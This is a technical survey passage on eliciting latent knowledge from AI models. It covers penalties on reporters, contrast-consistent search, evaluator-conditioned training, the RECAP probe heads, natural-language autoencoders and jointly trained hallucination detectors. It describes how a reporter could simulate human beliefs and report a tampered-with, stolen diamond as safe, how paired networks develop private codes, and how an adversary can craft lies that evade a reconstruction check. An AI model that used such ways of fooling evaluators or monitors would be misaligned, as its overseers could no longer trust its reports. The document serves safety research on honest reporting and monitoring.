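Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen later rips. The translator can answer "No" as soon as the predictor has computed the theft. The human simulator cannot answer until the predictor has also computed whether the screen will rip, because the viewer's belief depends on it.

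The advantage disappears if the thief tampers with the camera first and decides later whether to steal. Once the predictor has computed that the camera will always show a diamond, it is certain that the viewer will believe the diamond is safe, even though it may still be stolen. A reporter could stop as soon as it establishes either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is. This reporter would receive a lower penalty than the translator and would report that a stolen diamond was safe.

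### Making the reporter help to describe the predictor

A direct translator fits only one predictor, since it might check whether variable 38 equals variable 187, which would be meaningless in a different network. A human simulator works with any predictor that represents the video the same way. Christiano and colleagues proposed a penalty that increases with the logarithm of the number of predictors for which a reporter gives plausible answers. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a blog post about their report, compares trying a reporter on other predictors to testing a Chinese translator with a recording in Japanese or Klingon. If the translator produces an equally fluent translation, that translation is probably invented.

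They justify this in terms of compression. Given a description of how people think, a translation between human concepts and the predictor's variables also reveals a lot about the predictor, so the same parameters could help specify both the translator and the predictor. Suppose it takes 1,000 units of information to specify the predictor, 300 for the direct translator and 100 for the human simulator. Specified separately, the predictor and translator need 1,300 units in total, while the predictor and human simulator need 1,100. If 250 of the translator's units also describe the predictor, the predictor and translator need only 1,050, which is 50 fewer than the predictor and human simulator.

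Suppose the predictor applies the same few physical laws at every point of an enormous grid, so that 50 units specify it. The translator can share at most those 50 units, so its total is at least 300, compared with 150 for the human simulator. The human simulator can also avoid the penalty on working with many predictors by storing the 50-unit specification and giving nonsensical answers whenever the predictor does not match it. It then works with exactly one predictor, as the translator does, and is still smaller. However, a good predictor must also contain a great deal of knowledge about people, which no short set of laws provides. Christiano and colleagues doubted that this would be enough to make the penalty work, but did not rule it out.

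The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a related proposal from a competition the center held in early 2022. The proposal compresses the predictor's current state instead of its specification. A separate network, the compressor, turns the state into a short code from which the reporter must answer many questions. Another network tries to reconstruct the video from the code, and the compressor incurs a penalty if the reconstruction succeeds. The reporter then lacks the video it would need to simulate a viewer.

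The counterexample moves the simulation into the compressor, which still has access to the full state. The compressor can predict how a person would answer the questions and encode only those answers. This code is very short because it omits everything that has no meaning to people, and it preserves their mistakes. The Alignment Research Center, which awarded the proposal a prize, was unsure whether a network could compute such a code with a reasonable amount of computation, and thought that a real compressor would probably mix translation with simulation.

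### Consistency across scenes

A reporter's answers can each look plausible and still fit together badly. Suppose an action, X, often corrupts the camera's software. The predictor has learned this, but people don't know it. After X, the predictor assigns a probability of 49 per cent to tampering and 1 per cent to a successful defence of the diamond, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. A person who sees a safe-looking diamond considers tampering and a successful defence equally likely explanations. The human simulator therefore assigns about 25 per cent to each.

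| Reporter | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.5% | 6% |

In the human simulator's answers, the two events almost never happen together, because either one is enough to explain the video, whereas in the direct translator's answers they are independent. Penalising unexplained correlations of this kind would favour the translator.

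A more elaborate reporter could start from the human simulator's answers, look for suspicious correlations and adjust the answers to remove them. It would need to know in which direction people misjudge the effects of X. It could learn this by running the predictor on many scenes, but that would be slow. It might find the same errors using a model only twice the size of the human's, which would add negligible computation if the predictor is a trillion times larger. Christiano and colleagues call their argument "very far from watertight" and think that some consistency check may yet give the translator a large advantage.

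### Rewarding answers that vary

The competition drew 197 proposals, of which 32 won prizes and 24 received honourable mentions. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary more. If two scenes produce identical videos, but the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other, the human simulator gives the same answer for both, while the direct translator gives different answers. A reward for answers that are hard to predict, or that change when the predictor's state changes, should therefore favour the translator.

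However, the reporter can use the predictor's state as a random seed, an arbitrary number used to make a random choice. Suppose a person who saw the video would think there was a 70 per cent chance that the diamond was safe. The reporter could add up some activations and answer "safe" if the last digit of the total was 0 to 6 and "stolen" if it was 7 to 9. Its answers would now differ between many pairs of scenes with identical videos, and people would find them plausible, but they would be unrelated to where the diamond is.

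The largest group of prize-winning entries tried to fix this by rewarding answers that help another model, for instance to guess the predictor's activations. Answers based on a random seed may in principle contain information about the activations, but in a form that is very hard to use. The counterexample is a reporter that encodes a message in details people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon. The other model could learn the code even if the answers were false.

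Another entry proposed training reporters for a series of gradually more capable predictors. For a very simple predictor, direct translation may be the easiest way to answer. Training would penalise each later reporter for how much it differs from the previous one, so a small correction to the translator should incur a smaller penalty than a switch to simulation. The Alignment Research Center connects this to a common hope that models trained to be honest early will stay honest, because staying honest requires only small updates. The plan fails if the predictor learns a second, unrelated way of making predictions. The translator would then need a new part, and adding a human simulator for that part might be simpler.

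### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, applies a consistency loss to a linear probe on a real language model. It takes pairs of opposite statements, usually one question followed by "yes" and then by "no", and records the model's activation for each. It subtracts the average activation of the "yes" versions from every "yes" activation, and does the same for the "no" versions, so that the probe cannot simply detect the added word. The probe then outputs p⁺ for the statement and p⁻ for its negation. Its loss has two terms:

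consistency = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. Without the confidence term, a probe that always output 0.5 would have a loss of zero. The table gives the losses of four possible probes on "Copper conducts electricity" and "Copper does not conduct electricity".

| Probe | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
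| Mostly right | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Calls both true | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| Reversed | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The researcher fits the probe by choosing w and b to minimise the average total over many pairs, without any true/false labels. A probe that is mostly right has the same loss as its reverse, so the researcher still needs a few labelled examples to decide which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues found that CCS was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers across six models and ten sets of questions. It also stayed accurate when prompts led a model to answer wrongly.

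The main later objection, made by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023), is that many features besides truth satisfy the loss. Suppose half of the questions end with the word "banana". A probe could output 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no" when the word is present, and do the reverse when it is absent. Then p⁺ and p⁻ always add to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero, although the probe has learned nothing about the answers. Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe with the lowest possible loss exists for any yes-or-no property of the question. A linear probe can use such a property only if the activations encode it in a suitable direction, but in their experiments CCS picked up irrelevant words and the stated opinion of a fictional character. This may be why mixing question templates lowered CCS's share of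 the truth gap in Mistral 7B to about zero.

People's beliefs about a statement and its negation are also normally opposite, so CCS cannot distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator by its loss alone.

Like the penalties on reporters, CCS trains only the reader, so it can find information that is already readable in the model's activations but can't make that information easier to read.

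### What a worst-case counterexample shows

Christiano and colleagues reject a training strategy if they can describe one possible predictor for which it fails, however unlikely that predictor is. Such a counterexample shows that a penalty doesn't guarantee honest reporting, but not how often the penalty would fail with ordinary models. That depends on whether translation is longer or slower than simulation in trained networks. Christiano and colleagues assume it is in their counterexamples, but nobody has measured this.

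The researchers adopted this standard because a method that works on present systems might fail soon after systems surpass people, perhaps without much warning. They did not expect real models to be tidy Bayes nets, but they doubted that messier models would be easier to read. Their practical advice is less strict, which is to train many reporters with different penalties and data, and treat a plan as suspect if any one of them reports tampering.

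The counterexamples also apply to linear probes, but in a different way. A linear probe is too small to contain a model of human reasoning, but a language model trained on human text has probably learned to represent what people believe, and a probe could read that representation. Christiano and colleagues mentioned that a search for a neuron representing the diamond might instead find one for "human thinks there is a diamond". They gave little attention to reporters that reuse the predictor's knowledge of people, because they thought a reporter with its own model of people was the harder case, but reuse is the more realistic concern for probes on language models.

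We can't tell from the quirky models whether this happens. An informed person would know the correct answers to their sums, so a probe that tracked what such a person believes would have transferred from Alice to Bob just as well as one that tracked the truth.

### Training with a description of the evaluator

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) approach the same problem through the training data, without a separate reporter. They add a description of the evaluator to each training prompt, such as how biased or easily persuaded the evaluator is. After training, they replace that description with one of a better evaluator than any in the training data. They hope the model will attribute the flaws in its training signal to the flawed evaluators and leave those flaws out when the prompt describes a good one.

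In their first experiment, Harris and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on political texts written from four partisan viewpoints, two progressive and two conservative. Each training prompt named the viewpoint, while the test prompts described an unbiased evaluator instead. Another language model judged whether the trained model treated opposing requests on the same topic evenly. It did so in 64.8 per cent of pairs, compared with 49.8 per cent after training without descriptions and 49.4 per cent after training with shuffled descriptions. The original model, given the same unbiased description, scored 82.0 per cent, so the method recovered a little under half of the even-handedness lost through biased training. Harris and colleagues treat the figures as indicative only, because the judge and the model that wrote the training texts belong to the same family.

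The second experiment used reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model saw a sum of two one-digit numbers with a user's answer and had to say whether the answer was correct. When the answer was wrong, the model earned a reward of 1 for calling it incorrect and a reward of s for calling it correct, where s was the evaluator's suggestibility. During training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and the prompt gave it as a percentage from 33 to 100. At test time, the prompt gave a suggestibility of 0 per cent.

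| Training | False-positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Without descriptions | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled descriptions | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

When the descriptions were correct, the model learned to follow them in six of the nine runs. In the other three, it remained about as prone to agree with the user as the original model.

The reward explains part of the improvement. Across training, s averages 1, so a model without the description earns as much on average by accepting a wrong answer as by rejecting it. A model with the description can tell when s is below 1, which is when rejecting earns more. Since s was below 1 for half of the training range, training already rewarded the right answer on those prompts, and the test prompt extended a pattern the model had seen. But in the vault, an evaluator who doesn't notice the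 tampering never rewards a correct report of it.

The Alignment Research Center had raised a related objection to proposals that label training data with the quality of the evaluator. A model may fit such data most simply by learning what the actual evaluators would have rewarded at each level. It may then behave badly at levels that no actual evaluator reached. Harris and colleagues accept that a model might discount a description of the evaluator that seems implausible. They expect the model to give it some weight, since it is often the best information available about the evaluator, but they are not sure. Their experiments measured only the models' answers, so they do not show whether the training changed how much a probe could read from the activations.

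## Training linear heads alongside the model

Unlike CCS and the penalties on reporters, Dingeto's RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors) trains the model itself to keep chosen information readable. The predictors are linear heads on an intermediate layer.

### The objective

RECAP minimises

total loss = language-modelling loss + w × head loss

by adjusting the weights of the model and the heads at the same time. This is the general loss given earlier, with w in place of λ. The layer that the heads read is the tap layer, and the information they learn to predict is the designated content. A developer might designate the word "river", for example. One head then reads the activation at the tap layer and predicts whether "river" occurred in the last 64 tokens.

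If "river" occurred 50 tokens ago and has little bearing on the next token, the language-modelling loss barely trains the earlier layers to carry it forward. The head loss trains the layers below the tap to do so. The head also adjusts during training to wherever the model stores the information, so it doesn't go out of date as a frozen probe can.

A program computes the heads' targets (the correct answers they train on) from the text, without using the model. If the targets depended on the model's activations, training could lower the loss by changing the activations until the targets became trivial. Dingeto measured readability only with fresh probes, not with the heads.

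### Stories with known contents

The first experiments used small transformers, with eight layers and activations of 256 numbers, trained from scratch on 120,000 generated stories. Each story fills five slots in a fixed template: a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The heads read layer 4 at a point after the name, place and object but before the activity and ending. The model needs to retain the name past that point because it recurs later in the story, but it doesn't need to retain the place or object, which don't recur. A second set of stories, about a marketplace, had different slots and a less regular layout.

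RECAP made the designated slots fully decodable in all five runs, three on the first set and two on the second. The heads could decode nothing about slots the model had not yet reached. Those values were random, so a head could have predicted them only by memorising the training stories. This result shows that the heads did not succeed through memorisation.

The language-modelling loss rose by 0.001 nats. A nat is the unit of this loss when it uses natural logarithms, and it is easier to interpret as perplexity:

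perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Adding δ nats to the loss multiplies the perplexity by e^δ, so 0.001 nats raises it by 0.1 per cent.

This was an easy test, because the three slots before the tap have only 20 × 12 × 12 = 2,880 possible combinations, which an activation of 256 numbers can easily store. Even so, the slots may have competed for space. When Dingeto designated only some of them, the decodability of the others fell from 0.21–0.27 to 0.10–0.15. This result came from a single seed and did not recur in a larger model.

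### Two alternatives that failed

RECAP needs a target for every piece of designated content, but Dingeto also tried a penalty that needs no targets. A reader extracts what it can from the activation h, a second step rebuilds an approximate activation ĥ from what the reader recovered, and training penalises the distance between h and ĥ. This is meant to make the model store only what the reader can recover.

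The penalty improves the reconstruction by deleting from the activation whatever the reader does not recover, which Dingeto calls representation collapse. If an activation is (3, 2) and the reader recovers only the first entry, the reconstruction is (3, 0) and the squared distance is 2² = 4. Training can bring this distance to zero by shrinking the second entry to zero, which also erases the information it held. In the sandbox, the penalty removed slot content at every strength tested. Fresh probes lost accuracy too, so the information had not merely moved. Perplexity did not change, so the language-modelling loss did nothing to prevent the removal.

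The other alternative is to rely on a frozen probe. In the sandbox, the accuracy of frozen probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps in all three seeds. In larger models, as described earlier, frozen probes lost accuracy but remained useful.

The information was still there, in different coordinates. Dingeto ran the same texts through the old and new models, collected about 7,000 pairs of activations, and fitted an affine map, which multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant:

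h_old ≈ A h_new + c

The old probe then reads A h_new + c instead of h_new. Fitting the map requires only the paired activations, without true/false labels or slot values. The map restored the probes' performance in all nine cases, six of which involved models trained from different random seeds. Allowing only rotations recovered about half of the lost performance, so the model had also stretched or skewed its representation.

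The same repair works on larger models. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* tested it on fine-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. In all 111 cases in which a safety probe had gone stale, the repair recovered at least half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC back above 0.70. A full map isn't always necessary. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, re-estimating only the average activation produced about 76 per cent of the improvement in the false-alarm rate that came from re-estimating both the average and the spread.

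A developer who keeps a copy of the old model can usually repair the probe after drift, so drift is a weak argument for RECAP. The stronger argument is that realigning the probe can recover only what the new model still stores.

### Pythia-160M

To test RECAP on real text, Dingeto continued training Pythia-160M, a public language model with 160 million parameters, on 500 million tokens. The heads read layer 6 and predicted whether each of a list of common words had occurred in the last 64 tokens (presence targets) and which of those words was eight tokens back (identity targets). Dingeto also trained a control model on the same text in the same order, without heads.

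| Designated words | Presence loss | w | Added loss, in nats | Change in perplexity | Fresh probe's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | – | – | – | – | 0.77–0.80 |
| 8 | Unbalanced | 1.0 | +0.047 | +4.8% | 1.000 |
| 64 | Unbalanced | 1.0 | +0.064 | +6.6% | 0.95–0.97 |
| 64 | Balanced | 0.1 | +0.010 | +1.0% | 0.97–0.99 |
| 512 | Balanced | 1.0 | +0.14 to +0.20 | +15% to +22% | 0.97–0.99 |

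The fourth row gives the main result. For 64 words with a balanced loss (explained below), a fresh probe's AUC was between 0.97 and 0.99, and the language-modelling loss rose by an average of 0.010 nats across three pairs of runs (95 per cent interval −0.015 to +0.034). For a model with a perplexity of 20, that is a rise to 20.2, with an interval from 19.7 to 20.7. Perplexity may not rise at all, but a rise of 3 per cent would also fit the data.

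Most of the other rows come from single runs, which are noisy. With 64 words and the unbalanced loss, the added loss was +0.064 at w = 1.0, +0.027 at 0.3, +0.052 at 0.1 and −0.003 at 0.03. A smaller w should not increase the added loss, so differences of 0.02 or 0.03 nats between single runs are weak evidence of a real effect.

The improvement over the control is much larger than a regulariser could have achieved in the earlier logic experiments, where fresh probes on ordinary models were already almost perfect. Those models needed the information for their task, whereas a word from 50 tokens ago often has no effect on the next token. RECAP seems most useful for information like this, which ordinary training does little to preserve. The improvement was limited to words on the list, and words that no head predicted stayed at the control's level in all eight runs with heads.

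Model size could matter too. Ravulapalli and Chadha gave Pythia models lists that paired items with tasks, and tested whether a probe could recover the task for a given item. In models with at least 1 billion parameters, the accuracy of a middle-layer probe rose during pretraining and ended between 0.65 and 0.71, compared with 0.167 for guessing among the six listed tasks. In the 160-million-parameter model, probe accuracy never rose reliably above guessing. A larger control model might therefore keep more of RECAP's designated content by itself, leaving less for the heads to add.

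### The head that always predicts "absent"

The failure with 512 words, mentioned earlier, happened with an unbalanced loss, the usual readability loss averaged over all 64-token windows. The losses of three possible heads for a word that occurs in 1 per cent of the windows show how this loss can fall without the word becoming readable.

| Head | Unbalanced loss | Balanced loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always outputs 0.5 | 0.693 | 1.379 |
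| Always outputs 0.01 | 0.056 | 4.615 |
| Outputs 0.9 if the word is present, 0.1 if absent | 0.105 | 0.210 |

The second head ignores the activation and has an AUC of 0.5, while the third separates the two cases perfectly and has an AUC of 1. The second head still has the lower unbalanced loss, because almost all windows lack the word and the third head is slightly wrong about each of them. A head that starts by predicting probabilities near 0.5 can remove 92 per cent of its loss by learning that the word is rare. A perfect head would also remove the remaining 0.056, but this gain is small, and the loss averages over all 512 words, so each word contributes very little to the gradient.

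Class balancing multiplies the loss on windows that contain the word by the inverse of its frequency, which is 100 here, so that both kinds of window count about equally. The head that always outputs 0.01 becomes the worst of the three, and no constant output can bring the balanced loss below about 1.38. A head can do better only if the activations differ between the two cases, so the gradient keeps pushing the model to make them differ. Dingeto capped the multiplier at 100, which leaves words that appear in fewer than 1 in 100 windows partly unbalanced.

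Balancing the loss restored the AUC to between 0.97 and 0.99 across all 512 words. The cleanest comparison used 64 words and the same weight, w = 0.1, for both losses. The AUC was 0.79 to 0.81 with the unbalanced loss, about the control's level, and 0.97 to 0.99 with the balanced loss. Identity targets did not need this correction, since a head that always predicts the same word out of 64 is nearly always wrong. These targets were still 95 per cent decodable at w = 0.03.

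It is harder to explain why the model predicted text much worse with 512 designated words. The activation has 768 entries, so giving each of 512 words a readable direction may leave less room for predicting text. But that run also used a weight ten times that of the balanced run with 64 words, and the results do not separate the two possible causes.

### Training after the heads are removed

Developers usually train a language model in several stages, so Dingeto tested whether the content stays readable when a later stage leaves out the heads. Dingeto fine-tuned the RECAP and control models on web text with only the language-modelling loss, and fitted new probes at each checkpoint.

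| Steps without heads | RECAP: AUC for presence | RECAP: accuracy for identity | Control: AUC for presence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98–0.99 | 99% | 0.77–0.80 |
| 250 | 0.83–0.85 | 32% | 0.77–0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.81–0.82 | 18% | 0.77–0.80 |
| 2,000 | 0.79–0.81 | 17% | 0.77–0.79 |

Most of the gain disappeared within 250 steps. Each checkpoint had a fresh probe, so drift cannot explain the decline. New text from the original source gave the same result, so the change of corpus was not the cause either. Applying the head loss on every tenth step kept the presence AUC between 0.85 and 0.90 and the identity accuracy at 89 per cent. A developer would therefore have to keep applying the head loss, at least intermittently, through every later stage of training.

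The rapid decay suggests that the upper layers made little use of the designated content. Replacing the activation at the tap barely changed the model's behaviour, which supports this. RECAP is therefore a clear case of information that a probe can read but the model hardly uses.

### Natural-language autoencoders

RECAP began as a remedy for a weakness in natural-language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in ordinary words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them from two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, takes an activation h and writes a description z. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and outputs an estimate ĥ of the activation. Both train to reduce

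reconstruction loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The verbaliser and reconstructor copies first learn from summaries of the preceding text, because otherwise the verbaliser writes nonsense. The reconstructor then learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that give a smaller error. The model under study does not change.

The descriptions can be useful. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions referred to the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

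But a description can achieve a low reconstruction loss without being true. If an activation encodes that a scene is outdoors but not where, "in the forest" and "in the meadow" may produce the same reconstruction and receive the same reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this and report that false claims about the text remained common throughout training. For a passage on Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details.

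Dingeto audited a public NLA for Qwen2.5-7B by replacing one claim at a time with a false alternative. The original descriptions had a reconstruction score of 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only about 2 per cent of the 1,517 specific claims lowered the score by more than 0.05 when changed. The test is insensitive, so this figure understates how many claims matter. However, paraphrasing a description preserved 89 per cent of the score, while hiding its content words preserved only 4 per cent, so the score seems to depend mainly on the general subject. Separate probes suggested that many of the details were not in the activation.

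*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found a similar result by comparing whole descriptions. The true description scored higher on reconstruction than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It scored higher than fluent alternatives with one, two or four false claims in only 56 to 64 per cent of comparisons. A description can therefore identify its activation and still be wrong about particular facts, which is also the central argument of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026).

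Another failure in the sandbox was that the two networks developed a private code, in which false words carried information about the activation. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, but the description placed her at a market with a mirror. Changing "market" to another place made the reconstruction worse, so the reconstructor was relying on the word even though it was false. Such codes appeared in all five standard runs, and a separately trained reconstructor mostly could not use them. They may be less of a problem in large NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing their descriptions or translating them into French did little damage to the reconstruction, whereas either change would break a code that depended on exact wording.

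### RECAP's effect on the descriptions

Dingeto used the same procedure to train new NLAs on the RECAP models and the controls. In the sandbox, the descriptions of RECAP models gave the designated content correctly almost every time, and the private codes did not appear.

The improvement on Pythia-160M was smaller. When the RECAP verbaliser claimed that a word was in the text, it was right 44 to 46 per cent of the time, compared with 0 to 6 per cent for the control. It made fewer claims than the control but also found more of the designated words that were present (29 against 7 per cent), so making fewer claims does not explain the difference. A fresh probe set to find the same share of the words was right about 80 per cent of the time. Neither a larger reader nor a direct reward for truth closed the gap between the verbaliser and the probe, which suggests that the verbaliser loses information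 from the activation as it writes.

An auditor can use a probe to check the verbaliser's claims. On the RECAP model, a fresh probe ranked true claims above false ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 on the control. At one threshold, the probe flagged 93 per cent of the false claims, and 87 per cent of the claims it flagged were false.

In a harder test, an adversary lied deliberately by replacing a true word in a description with an absent one, choosing the replacement that least reduced the reconstruction score. This removed about 87 per cent of the penalty for a random lie. The probe on the RECAP model still separated true words from lies with an AUC of 0.95, while the control's probe fell to 0.51. The advantage did not extend to words outside the designated list, for which even random lies gave an AUC of 0.66 on the RECAP model and 0.70 on the control. The adversary could change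 only the description. The experiment did not include a model trained to alter the activations that the probe reads, which would be a more serious threat.

Other researchers have tried to improve the reader instead. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single reconstructed activation with a distribution over all the activations that would fit a description, and reports that this slows the growth of false claims during training. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) gives the verbaliser activations from several layers and positions, since a detail missing from one activation may be present in another. The paper's changes also reduced false claims, although long training could make the NLAs worse at some auditing tasks. Neither method can recover a detail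 that is missing from all of the model's activations.

### Heads inside the path to the output

RECAP's heads sit beside the main computation, so the model can store designated content and then ignore it. Steerling-8B, a model from Guide Labs, puts its heads in the path to the output. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how it splits the final activation into three parts:

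h = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

A head estimates the strength kᵢ of each labelled concept in the text. Each concept also has a learned vector Kᵢ, and the first part is the sum of all the kᵢKᵢ. The second part has the same form but uses unlabelled concepts. Because the output layer is linear, a concept adds exactly kᵢ(Kᵢ·W) to the logit of a token whose output weights are W, and removing the concept subtracts the same amount. For example, if a concept has strength 0.8 and Kᵢ·W is 1.5, it adds 1.2 to the logit.

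The remainder is h minus the first two parts, so the three always sum to h, and the model could in principle put everything in the remainder. Training discourages this by randomly dropping the remainder. The labels come from a separate network, which annotated more than a trillion tokens using a library of over 33,000 concepts.

Madsen and colleagues found that the concept heads imposed a small penalty that did not grow over a thousandfold range of training compute. Steerling-8B scored within about 10 per cent of the average of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. These are the developer's own results, and Steerling-8B, unlike most language models, fills in masked tokens rather than always predicting the next one. Still, the results make it more plausible that supervised heads remain practical well beyond 160 million parameters.

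### From words to beliefs

Dingeto's evidence comes from a single-author preprint, and many of the results on Pythia rest on one run each. The larger uncertainty is whether the method would work for facts as well as words. A program can label every word in a text correctly using almost no compute, and the model only has to retain information from its input. To form a belief about whether a statement is true, the model has to draw on its knowledge, and no program can determine the correct label from the text alone.

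If a developer replaced the word targets with human judgements of true and false, the head loss would make the model's judgement easier to read where it matched the labeller's, but would push the activation towards the labeller's answer where the two differed. A fresh probe could then score perfectly by reading what the model had learned about the labels, even if the model's own judgement had become no easier to read, or had become harder. This is the same human simulator problem, but the training would now shape the model as well as the reader.

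The developer must also choose the content in advance. The results for undesignated words suggest that supervising one set of facts may do little for others, including any the developer did not think to list. RECAP also does not train the model to report what the heads can read. Dingeto did not test whether the model answered questions more honestly, and the small effect of replacing the tap activation gives little reason to expect that it would.

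## Training hallucination detectors jointly with the model

RECAP's heads predict which words occurred in a text, and a program can check their predictions. Two other experiments attach a head that predicts whether part of an answer is a hallucination, meaning that it is false or unsupported by the available evidence. In both, the head's gradient also trains the model, which changes the activations the head reads. Feature rewards, by contrast, score answers using the activations of a frozen model.

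### Labelling names, dates and citations

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities*, built a detector that scores every token of a long answer as the model writes it. They concentrated on entities such as names, dates, quantities and citations, because an invented entity occupies specific tokens. To collect answers with many entities, they used an existing prompt set, LongFact, and wrote one ten times larger, LongFact++. Most of the LongFact++ prompts are questions on narrow topics in fields such as medicine, law and history, and the rest are requests for biographies, research references or the background of famous court cases.

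Claude Sonnet 4 extracted the entities from each answer, searched the web for them and labelled each one "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". The last two labels count as hallucinated.

The researchers checked these labels in three ways. People who had not seen the labels agreed with 84 per cent of them in a sample of 50. The researchers also had a language model reword passages from Wikipedia as dialogue and insert 904 errors. The labeller found 729 of these (80.6 per cent) and missed the rest only because it did not extract them as entities. In the unaltered text, it wrongly marked 15.8 per cent of entities as hallucinated. Obeso and colleagues warn that the labeller probably makes more mistakes on real answers, which are harder to check than Wikipedia. Finally, they had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, label 224 of the answers. The detectors' AUC was only about 0.01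 higher against its labels than against the original ones.

### A loss for entities of several tokens

The head is a linear probe that outputs a probability pᵢ for each token. Its loss has two parts:

probe loss = (1 − ω) × token loss + ω × span loss

The token loss is the usual readability loss, summed over all tokens. Tokens inside an entity get the entity's label, and all others get 0. Since most tokens lie outside any entity, those inside get ten times the weight. The span loss applies the same formula once per entity, using only the highest pᵢ among its tokens.

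The span loss is useful because the labels are coarser than the errors. If someone was born in 2004 and the model writes "born in 2002", only the final token, "02", is wrong, but the label covers the whole phrase. The table compares three possible heads on this phrase, leaving out the factor of ten.

| Head | "born" | "in" | "20" | "02" | Token loss | Span loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags the wrong token | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 8.40 | 0.11 |
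| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.77 | 0.69 |
| Flags everything | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.11 |

The token loss is highest for the first head, which is the most precise, and lowest for the head that flags everything. The span loss is equally low for both, but it still penalises false alarms. If 2002 were correct, the label would be 0 and a single score of 0.9 would give a loss of 2.30.

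The span loss gives a gradient only to the highest-scoring token in each entity, and early in training that token is more or less arbitrary. Obeso and colleagues therefore start with ω at 0, so that every token contributes, and raise it to 1 during training.

### How much changing the model adds

The researchers compared a linear probe on the unchanged model with a "LoRA probe", which trains LoRA adapters in the model together with the linear head. They also tested semantic entropy, which needs no access to activations. This method samples ten continuations from the point just before an entity, groups them by meaning and measures how evenly they are spread across the groups. If all ten have the same meaning, the entropy is zero, so the method can miss an error that the model makes consistently.

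These are the AUCs for Llama-3.3-70B:

| Test set | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe | Gain from LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 | 0.038 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 | 0.033 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 | 0.034 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 | 0.011 |

On LongFact, the LoRA probe beats semantic entropy by 0.191. Probing the unchanged model accounts for 0.153 of that gain, and changing the model adds the remaining amount, just under 0.04. At a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, changing the model raises the share of hallucinated entities detected from 65 to 72 per cent. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* also found that a light probe on unchanged hidden states performs about as well as methods that sample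 many answers, in models with up to 405 billion parameters.

The LoRA probe's score comes from the head that trained with the model. Such a score is usually a poor test of readability, but this head is linear and the test prompts were not in its training data, so the adapted activations must contain a linear direction with at least this AUC. Because the unadapted model wrote the test answers, the scores do not establish how well the detector would work on answers written with the adapters switched on.

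### Two ways to protect the model's behaviour

With nothing but the probe loss, the adapters are free to damage the model's writing. Obeso and colleagues therefore minimise

total loss = (1 − λ) × probe loss + λ × regularisation

where the regularisation is either the language-modelling loss or a KL penalty towards the original model. The regularisation here protects the model's outputs, and the probe loss is the part that makes information readable. At λ = 0.5, the two have equal weight.

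The researchers measured the effect on Llama-3.1-8B by testing it on MMLU and having GPT-4.1 compare its answers with the original model's. A win rate of 50 per cent means that the two models did equally well in the comparison.

| Training | λ | KL divergence | Win rate | MMLU accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, model unchanged | – | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% | 0.854 |
| LoRA, no regularisation | 0 | 0.105 | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.894 |
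| LoRA, language-modelling loss | 0.01 | 0.050 | 34.4% | 67.4% | 0.894 |
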